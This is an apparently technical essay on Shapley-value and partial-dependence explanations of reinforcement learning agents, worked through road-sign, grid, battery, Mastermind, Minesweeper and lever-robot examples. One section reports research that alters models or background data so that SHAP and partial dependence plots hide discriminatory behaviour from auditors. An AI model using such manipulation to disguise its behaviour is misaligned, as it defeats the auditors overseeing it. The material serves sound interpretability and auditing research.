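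Distance gets half of the credit in every row, although the vehicle only follows the arrows. This comes from the conditional treatment, because each distance occurs with only one arrow. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the attributions for a vehicle that picks a turn at random whenever it can't see the arrow, even if it can see the distance. The arrow then gets the full 0.5 for the first turn and all 5 points of return at the second junction, and the distance gets nothing. So even with two variables and two states, the attributions depend on what one assumes the agent would do with less information.

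### Why the return game changes only one state

If the vehicle could see neither sign and turned right at the first junction, it would have to guess at the second, and its expected return would be 3 instead of 8. The attributions at the first junction would then include the 5 points lost at the second. Beechey and colleagues change the agent's behaviour only in the state being explained, so that any change in return comes from the values observed in that state.

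The change applies every time the agent is in that state, which matters if the agent can be there more than once. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a small grid, losing 1 point per move and gaining 10 at the goal. In one corner the best move is east, and a wall blocks the way north. An agent that knows neither of its coordinates goes north with probability 6/7, because north is the best move in most of the squares it visits. Each time it goes north, it hits the wall, stays in the corner and has to choose again without its coordinates. It needs seven moves on average to get out, so its return falls from 6 to 0. If it lacked the coordinates only on its first try, the return would be about 5.1.

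Observing a variable can also lower the expected return. In the neighbouring square, the best move is north, and an agent that observes neither coordinate picks it with probability 6/7. If the agent observes only its vertical coordinate, it cannot distinguish this square from the corner, and the probability falls to 2/3. The vertical coordinate therefore has a negative attribution for return, about −0.17.

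The return game removes a variable in only one state, which is a problem in tasks with many small steps. A robot that makes dozens of decisions per second almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it loses the variable for only a fraction of a second, and even a vital variable may get a tiny attribution. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also proposed a global version, in which the agent lacks the variable in every state, and averaged the result over the steady-state distribution. On the grid, the horizontal coordinate gets 1.43 points and the vertical one 0.64. The global version seems better suited to finding out which sensors an agent needs, but it no longer explains a single decision.

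### What a value function leaves out

Tic-tac-toe gives the clearest case against explaining a value function to understand how an agent plays. The agent plays X, and neither it nor its opponent ever makes a mistake, so every game ends in a draw, with a return of 0. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent threatens to complete a line, and the agent loses unless it takes the bottom-centre square.

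Shapley values for the value function are zero for all nine squares because every position the agent reaches has a value of zero, so information about a square never changes the prediction. In the return game, the opponent's two squares have the largest attributions, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The zeros correctly show that no square helps predict the result, but they don't explain why the agent blocked. They also depend on averaging only over positions that occur in play. The SHAP package combines squares from different boards, and some of these composites may be lost positions, so its attributions could differ from zero without explaining the block any better.

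The opposite error, already noted for Q-values, is to credit a variable that doesn't affect the choice of action. In the grid example used for that objection, north is the best move everywhere, but the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 in the starting row only because the goal is further away than average.

Shapley values for a value function can sometimes reflect what an agent does, as a dice game in Beechey and colleagues' extended paper suggests. Their 2023 conclusion from the earlier examples, that these values have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent", is therefore too strong. In the dice game, an agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each choice, the game ends with probability 0.5, and it pays 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In all 36 states, a die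 has a negative attribution for predicted return exactly when the agent re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for instance, the attributions are −0.22 and +0.23. A low die reduces the predicted return and can also be re-rolled, so the attributions happen to show which dice the agent re-rolls. The tic-tac-toe example shows that such a match is not guaranteed.

The action game also gives an incomplete explanation. In one square of another of the 2023 grids, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely, which an analyst who explains only the probability of the chosen action would miss.

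### The three games in one episode

A small version of Mastermind shows how the three sets of attributions change as an agent gathers information. The secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent has three guesses and loses a point for every wrong one. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place (the position clue) and how many are correct but misplaced. The 16 state variables are the cells of the board, which record the guesses and clues.

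The agent always plays AA at the start of the game, when the board is empty. For this action, the empty cells of the first row have large positive attributions because they identify the start of the game. For return, all attributions are zero because every first guess is equally good. For predicted return, the same empty cells have large negative attributions because the penalties are still to come.

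The secret code is AB, so the position clue is 1, which leaves AB and BA as possibilities. The agent tries BA. The position clue now has a large positive attribution for both action and return, because it narrows down the codes. Its attribution for predicted return is large and negative, because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code, whereas a clue of 1 leaves two. Once the agent has seen the response to BA, only AB remains. The previous guess and its clues then have high attributions in all three games, because they identify the right move, lead to the best available return and let the agent predict that return.

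The position clue's negative attribution is the most likely to mislead. The agent relied on the clue, but a reader who takes the attribution as a measure of usefulness would conclude that the clue hindered the agent.

### What earlier studies explained

Most earlier applications of SHAP to agents explain the action. Beechey and colleagues place studies of drone navigation, automatic docking, robotic lever manipulation and production control in this group. The group also includes *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021), whose stated goal was to justify the agent's behaviour. These studies use the action game with the marginal treatment when the action is a continuous amount, but face the problem of averaging action numbers when it is chosen from a list.

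*Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla, 2019) avoided that problem by explaining the probability that an agent selects each phase of a traffic light. Beechey and colleagues object only that the study doesn't specify which distribution of states supplies the stand-in values, so one can't say what the attributions are relative to.

Other studies explain a value function, and so use the prediction game. One application is emergency control in power systems. Beechey and colleagues also place *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) in this group, although its abstract describes explaining the agent's policy and the effect of each feature on each action. The mismatch is understandable because the agent uses deep Q-learning, so its network has one output per action,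 but each output is a predicted return. SafeRL-Lite also belongs in this group because it explains Q-values, whereas the ASSUME tutorial and Engelhardt and colleagues use the action game.

According to Beechey and colleagues, no earlier study explained the return actually obtained. One practical reason is that SHAP only requires running the model on altered inputs, whereas the return game requires running the agent in its environment with altered behaviour, for every state and every coalition. Beechey and colleagues describe an example with 16 variables and about 175,000 states as near the limit of exact computation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beechey and Şimşek instead train neural networks to estimate the payoffs and the Shapley values.

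### Why signed attributions average to zero

It is tempting to summarise a whole policy by averaging each variable's attributions over all the states in a rollout. For the action game and the prediction game, Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi}}\bigl[\phi_i(s)\bigr] = 0$$

where $p^{\pi}$ is the steady-state distribution. The road signs are an example. For the probability of turning right, the direction has an attribution of +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. For predicted return, it has −0.25 and +0.25. The four SHAP values of the price in the battery example also add up to zero.

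In the proof, a coalition's payoff in a given state is the average output over all states that share the values of the coalition's variables. The average of this payoff over all the states the agent visits is the overall average output, regardless of which variables are in the coalition. Adding a variable therefore never changes the average payoff, so each marginal contribution averages to zero, and so does the Shapley value. Beechey and colleagues also describe the result as a consequence of the efficiency axiom, but that axiom alone only implies that the sum over all variables averages to zero, so a positive average for one variable could still offset a negative one for another.

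This proof relies on the conditional treatment, whereas the SHAP package uses the marginal one. Under the marginal treatment, the average is also zero if the explained states and the background have the same distribution, but for a different reason. The marginal payoff of a coalition takes the values of the coalition's variables from one random state and the remaining values from another. Swapping the two states gives the payoff of the complementary coalition, so both coalitions have the same average payoff. In the Shapley formula, a variable's average contribution to any coalition then cancels against its average contribution to the coalition of all the other variables not in the first one.

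Averaging raw SHAP values over a rollout will therefore give a result close to zero, even for the variable that matters most. The 2023 paper had defined a variable's global contribution to a model's predictions as this plain average. A clearly non-zero average is a sign that the background doesn't match the explained states, which can happen when the background comes from a replay buffer full of states from early training.

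This is one reason why SHAP importance plots use the mean absolute value, in which positive and negative values can't cancel out. However, the mean absolute value doesn't show direction. To keep the direction, one can average the signed values over a subset of states, such as the high-price states in the battery example, emergencies only, or one stretch of road.

Attributions for return don't have to average to zero, because each state has its own base value, the return the agent would get if it knew nothing there. In the road-sign example, each variable averages 1.25 points, half of the 2.5 it gets at the second junction. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether this average is useful. It seems reasonable to read it as what observing the variable is worth in a typical state, given the assumption about how the agent acts without it.

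### Attributions are not causes

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values measure contributions to a payoff and don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. Any explanation of a variable's attribution is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

They give an example of such a test in Minesweeper, on a four-by-four board with two hidden mines. In both of the consecutive positions they analyse, the same square has the largest attributions for action and return. The agent opens it in the first position, and only the number that appears there reveals where the second mine is. More puzzlingly, the unopened squares that hide the mines have negative attributions for return. Perhaps seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To check, they computed the attributions of each unopened square for the action of opening that same square. All were positive,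 which supports the hypothesis.

But the hypothesis isn't sufficient on its own. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that, in the earlier of the two positions, one mined square does not have a negative attribution for return, although seeing it unopened also makes the agent more likely to open it. The same observation raises the probability of the best move much more. The return depends on all of the agent's possible moves, so the attribution for one move doesn't determine the attribution for return.

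A mistake in the authors' 2023 paper is an even better argument for caution. The paper included the Taxi task, in which an agent drives across a grid to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. For a state in which the taxi is on its way to the passenger, the paper reported that the vertical coordinate contributed much more to the return than the horizontal one. It explained that an agent given only the horizontal coordinate might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place, losing 10 points, and that adding the vertical coordinate removes this risk.

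In 2025, the authors reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. In the corrected results, the horizontal coordinate contributes more. They don't consider their original reasoning entirely wrong, since the danger it describes exists. But that reasoning covered only what happens when the vertical coordinate joins the horizontal one, whereas a Shapley value averages over all coalitions, including those with the passenger's location and the destination. With four variables, there are eight coalitions that a variable can join, and you can usually find one that fits whatever number the software returns. As with the CartPole labels, the swapped coordinates came with an explanation that made physical sense.

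### Rivals and extensions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL attributes an agent's return to its observations but can't explain why the agent chose one action over another. They propose counterfactual Shapley values, which take the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative and divide it among the state variables. A variant uses the average difference between the best action and all the alternatives.

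The objection applies to the return game, but not to SVERL as a whole. The 2023 paper already included the action game, and an analyst can subtract the attributions for one action from those for another. Counterfactual Shapley values, the partial remedy from the previous section, do this with Q-values. In one corner of a three-by-three grid, the ordinary Shapley values of the two coordinates are 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action, moving right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for an alternative. The counterfactual values are the differences, 0 and 2. Shi and colleagues find these easier to interpret because moving right changes only the second coordinate.

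The payoffs are more questionable. Shi and colleagues train a separate policy for every subset of variables, so the attributions compare several agents rather than explain one. They also set the payoff to zero when no variables are known. On this grid, moving right is the best action in every square, and an agent that knew nothing about its position could still learn to do it, so the action game would give both coordinates zero. But with the payoff for no known variables set to zero, the attributions have to add up to the full advantage of moving right, and most of it goes to the second coordinate. This may fairly describe which coordinate the move affects, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to observe that coordinate.

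*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in a recorded episode, rather than the state variables, as the players in the Shapley calculation. It estimates how much each action contributed to the outcome so that training can redistribute the reward accordingly.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) extends this more directly, pointing out that the return game can give zero to a variable that plays a large part in the environment's dynamics. For example, wind may largely determine how far a glider gets, but if the agent steers the same way in any wind, observing the wind adds nothing to the return. Zero is therefore the correct result for the return game, and the prediction game would pick up the wind's effect. Still, a zero in the return game doesn't mean that a variable is irrelevant to the outcome. *BXRL* also notes that the original paper validated the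 method only in environments small enough to solve exactly, not on neural network policies.

Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing the return with any number that measures a recurring behaviour. For tailgating, they propose the average probability that a driving agent doesn't slow down, over a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is close. Shapley values would then show how much each variable contributes to tailgating in general rather than to one decision. They haven't implemented this, but methods for explaining single actions already provide much of what measures of this kind need. The payoff is an average of action-game payoffs, so by linearity the attributions are the average action attributions over the chosen observations. These averages would be zero if the observations were representative of everything the agent encounters, but a set limited to close following can give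 a signed summary that doesn't cancel out.

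## Correlated state variables and states the agent never visits

An agent's actions help decide which states occur, so its policy creates much of the correlation between state variables. A driving agent that always slows down before a sharp bend never visits a state that combines high speed with a sharp bend, whereas a more reckless agent on the same roads would visit many. The correlation often gets stronger as training makes the agent's behaviour more regular. In housing data, by contrast, floor area and number of rooms rise together whatever model an analyst fits.

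When state variables are correlated, SHAP and partial dependence plots can combine values that never occur together. For a driving agent, a partial dependence plot for speed includes 120 km/h in a hairpin bend, and KernelSHAP's composite states can contain the same combination. The network returns an output for such states, but training may have done little to shape that output. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies using the SHAP package on agents had implicitly assumed that the state variables were independent. The problem isn't solved. In their 2026 survey, Palar and colleagues write that explanation methods struggle with highly correlated inputs and with dynamical systems, and explaining an agent usually involves both.

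### Two networks with the same behaviour

Suppose electricity is cheap every night and expensive every day. A battery agent charges at night and sells everything during the day, so it observes only two states, a low price with an empty battery and a high price with a full one. The two states are equally common.

This behaviour could come from network A, which uses only the price and sells when it is high, or from network B, which uses only the charge and sells when the battery is full. Both networks do the same thing in every state that occurs, so even a long recording of the agent can't show which one it has.

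SHAP can be used to explain the decision to sell when the price is high and the battery is full. The base value is 0.5 because the agent sells in half of the recorded states. Under the marginal treatment, the payoff when only the charge is known is calculated by keeping the battery full and drawing prices from the record. Half of the draws combine a full battery with a low price, which the agent has never observed. Network A doesn't sell in that state, so the payoff stays at 0.5. If only the price is known, network A always sells and the payoff is 1. The price therefore gets the whole 0.5 difference between the base value and the payoff of 1, and the charge gets 0. For network B, the charge gets 0.5 and the price gets 0.

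Under the conditional treatment, a full battery implies a high price and vice versa, so either variable is enough to predict the sale. Each variable gets a SHAP value of 0.25, regardless of which network the agent has.

| Explanation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value of price | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP value of charge | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP value of price | 0.25 | 0.25 |
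| Conditional SHAP value of charge | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial dependence at a low price | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partial dependence at a high price | 1 | 0.5 |

For network B, partial dependence on the price is flat at 0.5, because at either price one of the two altered states has a full battery. A reader of this plot would conclude that the price is irrelevant to the agent. That is correct for the network's calculation but describes the agent's behaviour poorly, since the agent sells only when the price is high.

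The marginal values for any network that behaves like these two follow from two numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the network sells at a low price with a full battery, and $q$ the probability that it sells at a high price with an empty one. Then

$$\phi_{\text{price}} = \frac{1 + q - p}{4} \qquad \phi_{\text{charge}} = \frac{1 + p - q}{4}$$

The agent never visits the states that $p$ and $q$ describe, yet $p$ and $q$ alone determine how the credit is split between the price and the charge. Network A has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. A network that sells only if the price is high and the battery is full has $p = q = 0$, which gives the price and the charge 0.25 each.

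When the output is a probability, both values stay between 0 and 0.5. If the output is an amount of power, it can be far larger in an unvisited state than in any visited one. Suppose that in the states the agent visits, a network sells 1 kW at a high price with a full battery and nothing at a low price with an empty one. In the unvisited states, it would output 10 kW at a high price with an empty battery and nothing at a low price with a full one. For a sale of only 1 kW, the same formulas give the price a SHAP value of +2.75 kW and the charge a value of −2.25 kW.

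### The case for each treatment

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of treatment depends on what the explanation is for, because the marginal treatment is true to the model and the conditional one is true to the data. They examined models of credit risk and of biological data, and a different treatment worked better in each.

The strongest argument for using marginal values to explain an agent is that the correlation between price and battery charge may break. On a public holiday, the daytime price might stay low while the battery is full. Network A would hold, and network B would sell at a bad price. A faulty price sensor would mislead network A but have no effect on network B. The marginal values show this difference between the networks, but the conditional values are the same for both.

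Conditional values can also credit a variable that the network ignores, as they do with the charge in network A. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, calculate the size of this effect for a linear model with two variables, each with a variance of 1. The model multiplies the first variable by $\beta$ and ignores the second, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$. If one averages the squares of the conditional SHAP values over all inputs, the results are

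$$\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2\right)\beta^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}\rho^2\beta^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the unused variable scores about half as much as the one the model uses, and as the correlation approaches 1 the scores become equal. The marginal treatment gives the used variable $\beta^2$ and the unused one 0. The conditional result still satisfies the nullity axiom, because the unused variable changes the payoffs by carrying information about the other one. But the axiom then doesn't guarantee, as many readers expect it to, that a variable the network ignores gets no credit.

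Beechey and colleagues argue that when variables depend on each other, the marginal treatment may query the policy on composite states that aren't valid, and that nobody can interpret the resulting change in behaviour. They also give little weight to the guaranteed zero for unused variables, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, which makes a truly unused variable rare "except in contrived examples". Networks A and B are such examples. In a real network, $p$ and $q$ would probably depend partly on the random initial weights and on what the agent happened to try early in training. An explanation that depends on $p$ and $q$ could therefore change if the same agent were trained again, even if its behaviour stayed the same. The conditional values would not change, which suits an auditor who wants to know what information the agent's trades reflect.

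Some composite states are missing from the record even though they are possible, such as a low price with a full battery. The network's output for such a state shows how the agent would act there. Other composite states are impossible, such as one that puts a robot's hand somewhere its joint angles rule out. Unless a sensor fails, the robot will never observe that state, so the network's output for it has no bearing on what the robot will do. The marginal treatment seems easy to defend for possible states and hard to defend for impossible ones, but a single SHAP value can average over both.

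The conditional treatment is also harder to compute. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists its inputs as the case to explain, the model and a probability distribution. Using the recorded states as the distribution fails for continuous variables. A speed recorded to six decimal places probably appears in no other recorded state, so it identifies the state by itself, and the same is true of every other continuous variable. The value of each non-empty coalition is then the full output, so the variables share the difference from the base value equally, even if one of them is pure noise.

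Some smoothing or modelling is therefore necessary. The *shapr* package estimates conditional Shapley values for predictive models. For agents, Beechey and Şimşek train a second network to predict the policy's action probabilities while a placeholder hides a random subset of the variables. Many states look the same to this network, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional payoff. In a version of Mastermind with 53 states, where they could calculate exact payoffs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in versions with up to 36 variables and at least 280 billion states, but they had no exact values to compare with there. They add that recorded experience in large state spaces is only a sparse sample of the states the policy visits.

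### Causal SHAP and a robot that moves a lever

A third treatment uses assumptions about which variables affect which. In causal SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, the payoff of a coalition is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\bigr]$$

The term *do* means that someone sets the known variables to their values, as in an experiment. Missing variables that depend on them change accordingly, and the rest keep their usual distribution. So a variable gets credit for both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other variables. Marginal SHAP values include only the direct effect.

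Suppose the price affects the battery's charge, but not the reverse. Setting the price to high then fills the battery, as in the record, but filling the battery leaves the price equally likely to be low or high. For network A, causal SHAP gives the price 0.5 and the charge 0, as the marginal treatment does. For network B, it gives each 0.25, because the price affects the sale through the charge. To compute these values, the program still has to run the network on a low price with a full battery, so causal SHAP doesn't avoid unvisited states.

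*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) is an early comparison of the two kinds of Shapley values on a real robot. The agent controls an arm that moves a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. It observes eight variables: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs one movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. The researchers trained the agent in simulation, ran 15 test episodes on the physical arm and explained three moments, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. They used the episodes without these moments as the background.

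The information in the joint angles and the two distances largely overlaps because both describe where the arm is. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP to the joint angles. The contrast was clearest when the arm pulled the lever. There, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total size of KernelSHAP's values for the shoulder, the elbow and the gripper.

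Remman and colleagues conclude that the causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, reasoning that the agent needs information about the joint angles to control them. But they had also specified in causal SHAP that the joint angles affect the distances, which almost guarantees that credit moves from the distances to the joint angles. The result therefore shows that the assumed ordering matters, but they had no independent measure of what the network uses to show which explanation was better. In one respect, causal SHAP agreed less well with intuition. When the arm grasped the lever, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal values overall, which the researchers call "curious", since the agent needs information about the lever's position. They suspect that its credit went to variables earlier in the ordering.

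The software also required two assumptions that they didn't believe. They had to include the target angle in the ordering even though it has no causal connection with the other variables, so they put it first. Its SHAP values were about the same under both methods, as they should be for an independent variable. The ordering also implied that the joint angles affect the gripper's opening, because the software could not limit the angles' effect to the distances.

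Causal SHAP is harder to apply to an agent because many of the causal links between its variables run through time. The battery is full when the price is high because the agent bought electricity the night before, not because the high price filled it. More accurately, the time of day determines the price and, through the agent's earlier actions, the charge. If two variables only share a cause, setting one has no effect on the other, and causal SHAP gives the same values as the marginal treatment. For network B, the price then gets 0 instead of 0.25. To use causal SHAP, an analyst has to decide whether the price affects the charge or the two only share a cause, and the recorded states alone may not be enough to decide this.

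### Where the background states come from

All three treatments also depend on which policy produced the recorded states. Suppose the background comes from early training, when the battery agent acted at random and all four combinations of price and charge were equally common. The variables are then independent, so the conditional treatment gives the same values as the marginal one. For the same decision by the same network A, the price now gets 0.5 and the charge 0, instead of 0.25 each.

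Using states recorded from another agent can change the explanation even more. For example, an agent that never sells always has a full battery. Network B would sell in all of that agent's states, so the base value is 1 and both SHAP values are 0, even though network B's output depends entirely on the charge. Network B's partial dependence on the price is still flat, but at 1 instead of 0.5.

Beechey and Şimşek measured how the source of training states affected their estimates of conditional payoffs in the small Mastermind game. They trained the estimating network on states from the final policy, on states from the agent's training buffer, and on the same buffer with weights. Each state's weight was the probability of the recorded action under the final policy, divided by its probability under the policy that took it. Errors were largest with the unweighted buffer, smaller with the weighted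 buffer, and smallest with the final policy's states. Weights can't make up for states that the final policy visits but the buffer lacks.

New rollouts of the finished agent are therefore the natural source for conditional values. For marginal values, there is a trade-off. A well-trained agent's rollouts may contain the strongest correlations, so composites made from them are often unlike any recorded state. A training buffer covers more combinations, which the network has at least trained on, but the base value then describes an agent that was still learning.

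The size of the background sample also affects SHAP values. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a neural network using random background samples of different sizes from a medical data set. Both the SHAP values and the ranking of variables fluctuated from one sample to the next, though less with larger samples. The most and least important variables kept their ranks better than those in the middle. A larger sample reduces this random error for agents too, but it doesn't correct the error caused by taking states from the wrong policy.

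### Models that appear harmless

An explanation depends partly on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, so a developer can use those outputs to hide what the model does. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, altered models to behave differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that partial dependence creates. On data about car insurance claims and about criminal defendants, the altered models kept almost all of their original predictions, including the discriminatory ones, but the plots made the models look neutral. They built on work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues made SHAP and LIME produce misleading explanations in a similar way.

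Changing the data used to draw a partial dependence plot can also distort it, even when the model stays the same. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) changed the data in this way and could bend the curve towards a shape chosen in advance. The curves of more complex neural networks were easier to manipulate.

These demonstrations all concern predictive models. In research on agents, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reverse danger, in which attackers use explanations to choose which inputs to disturb. One study used them to attack teams of cooperating agents. Still, policies have no obvious immunity to manipulated explanations, since SHAP and partial dependence query them the same way they query predictive models. In the battery example, changing $p$ and $q$ can move the entire 0.5 from one variable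 to the other without affecting any sale.

An auditor can guard against altered data by recording new rollouts instead of accepting the developer's file. Exact conditional values offer some protection against altered models, because they don't depend on outputs for states that never occur. But most misleading explanations of agents are probably accidental. Training barely constrains a network's outputs in states the agent doesn't visit, and marginal explanations can depend on those outputs.

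### Accumulated local effects and other remedies

Accumulated local effects rely on small changes, so every altered state stays close to one the agent visited. Suppose price and charge are continuous and rise together. The price curve rises if the network uses only the price and is flat if it uses only the charge. The method therefore shows what the network computes, as the marginal treatment does, but with much less extrapolation.

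Some extrapolation remains. If price and charge always rise together, the agent never observes a price one cent higher with the same charge, so its behaviour in the visited states doesn't determine how the network reacts to even a change this small. The method offers no advantage in the original battery example, because the price has only two values. The smallest possible change is from high to low, and making it while the battery is full leads to the state that the agent never visits.

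Zhu and Apley use accumulated local effects to rank variables. In their tests on simulated and real data, the rankings were similar to those from marginal Shapley values when the model extrapolated well and more reliable when it extrapolated poorly, and they took far less computation. Independent tests would be welcome because Apley introduced accumulated local effects. Their tests also used predictive models rather than policies. Xin and colleagues cite Grömping (2020), who considers partial dependence conceptually sounder than accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects also don't replace SHAP for explaining a single decision, since each curve is an average over many states.

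A simpler remedy is to treat strongly correlated variables as one player. If price and charge always enter a coalition together, no composite separates them, and together they get 0.5 for either network. For the lever robot, the joint angles and the two distances could form a single player called "arm position". The analyst then can't tell which of the combined variables the network uses, but the conditional treatment doesn't show that either.

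Partial dependence plots also improve if the analyst takes the plotted values from the recorded states. Xin and colleagues note that evenly spaced values can make extrapolation worse, since some may lie where there are hardly any data. Recorded values avoid that problem, but they can still form impossible combinations with the other variables.

It also helps to compute both marginal and conditional SHAP values. If they are close, correlation probably has little effect on the explanation, but if they differ, the analyst can check whether the composite states responsible are possible. A simulator makes this easier for agents than for most predictive models, because one can often start an episode in a state the agent doesn't normally reach. For example, a single step from a state with a low price and a full battery distinguishes network A from network B.

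## Why SHAP and partial dependence can disagree about one agent

A SHAP plot can rank a state variable first even though the variable's partial dependence curve is flat. Correlation between variables can cause this. When the variables are independent, the usual cause is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. From here on, we assume that all variables are independent.

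### When the two methods must agree

A policy is additive if its output is a constant plus a separate effect for each variable:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

When variable $i$ joins a coalition, only one term of the payoff changes: the actual value of $g_i$ replaces its average. The change is the same for every coalition, so the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i(x) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

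The partial dependence curve for the same variable is $g_i$ plus a constant. Centring the curve (subtracting its average) gives exactly the SHAP value. For the heater policy, the curve is 38 per cent at 18 degrees and averages 32 per cent, so the SHAP value there is +6 percentage points.

Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved that in models that add up many decision trees, the SHAP values of an additively modeled variable run parallel to its partial dependence curve, even if the other variables interact with each other. In a model of insurance claims that treated the date and the worker's sex additively, the SHAP values of those two variables matched their curves in this way exactly, while the other variables' SHAP values scattered vertically.

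Whether SHAP and partial dependence agree depends on the scale of the output. Mayer's models were additive in the logarithm of the claim, and the plots matched on that scale. Many policy networks compute a score for each action and then convert the scores into probabilities. The probabilities are not additive even if the scores are. With two actions, an increase in score that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.996. Explaining the scores instead of the probabilities can therefore remove some of the disagreement.

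### A vehicle that steers around obstacles

A vehicle observes whether an obstacle is on its left or right and whether the vehicle is driving forward or reversing. It steers right if the obstacle is on the left when driving forward, or on the right when reversing. Otherwise it steers left. The four cases are equally common, and the output to explain is the probability of steering right.

We compute partial dependence on the obstacle's side by first setting the side to "left" in all four cases. The vehicle steers right in the two forward cases and left in the two reversing ones, so the average is 0.5. Setting the side to "right" also gives 0.5, so the curve is flat.

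For SHAP, take the case with the obstacle on the left and the vehicle driving forward. The payoff is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.5 with either variable known and 1 with both known, so

$$\phi_{\text{side}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$$

| Obstacle | Vehicle | Probability of steering right | SHAP value of side | SHAP value of driving direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | forward | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
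| left | reversing | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| right | forward | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| right | reversing | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both results are correct. The partial dependence curve is flat because the side alone predicts the steering no better than a coin flip. The two variables together predict it perfectly, and SHAP splits the credit for this between them.

The relation between the two methods is simple for any policy with two variables. Let $h_1$ be the centred partial dependence of the first variable, and let $h_{12}$ be whatever remains of the output after subtracting its average and both centred curves. Then

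$$\phi_1 = h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{12}$$

In the steering example, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_{12}$ is 0.5 or −0.5. In the battery example, $h_1$ is 0.25 for a high price and $h_{12}$ is 0.25 when the battery is also full, so the SHAP value is 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375. With more variables, SHAP divides each interaction equally among the variables involved. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) states that SHAP merges a variable's own effect with its interactions, while one-variable partial dependence plots ignore the interactions.

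Because of this merging, two different policies can have the same SHAP values in a given state. Suppose a second vehicle has an additive policy. It steers right with probability 1 when the obstacle is on the left and the vehicle is driving forward, 0.5 when only one of these is true, and 0 when neither is. With the obstacle on the left and the vehicle driving forward, both variables again have a SHAP value of 0.25. But if the obstacle were on the right, the probability would fall to 0.5 for the second vehicle and to 0 for the first. *InstaSHAP* (2025) generalizes this point with a theorem that SHAP succeeds on every model in a class only if the class has no interactions.

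### Finding the interaction

ICE curves show the interaction. As the obstacle moves from left to right, the curve falls from 1 to 0 for a vehicle driving forward and rises from 0 to 1 for a reversing one, so the two curves average to the flat partial dependence line.

Two-variable partial dependence sets both variables at once and averages over any others. Here it returns the four probabilities in the table, so averaging hides nothing. With more variables, it takes a lot of computation. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and a 20-by-20 grid of values with 1,000 recorded states requires 400,000 runs of the policy per pair. It therefore helps to have some idea beforehand of which variables interact.

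A SHAP dependence plot can show that the effect of the obstacle's side depends on the driving direction. In the plot for the obstacle's side, the dots at "left" lie at +0.25 and −0.25, and colouring them by driving direction separates the two groups. But the slope of such a plot can mislead. If the obstacle moves from left to right while the vehicle drives forward, the probability of steering right falls by 1, while the SHAP value of the side falls by only 0.5. The other half of the fall appears in the SHAP value of the driving direction, even though the direction hasn't changed.

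The slope can even have the wrong sign. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value of age rose with age. Increasing only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of the other variables also depend on age.

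They propose measuring how much a variable's SHAP values vary among states that share the same value of that variable. If this leftover variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of $d$ variables, an additive model, which sums one curve per variable, can reproduce the output with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. In the steering example, the leftover variance is 0.25², or 0.0625, for both variables, so the bound is 0.25. The best additive model of this policy always predicts 0.5, and its error is exactly 0.25.

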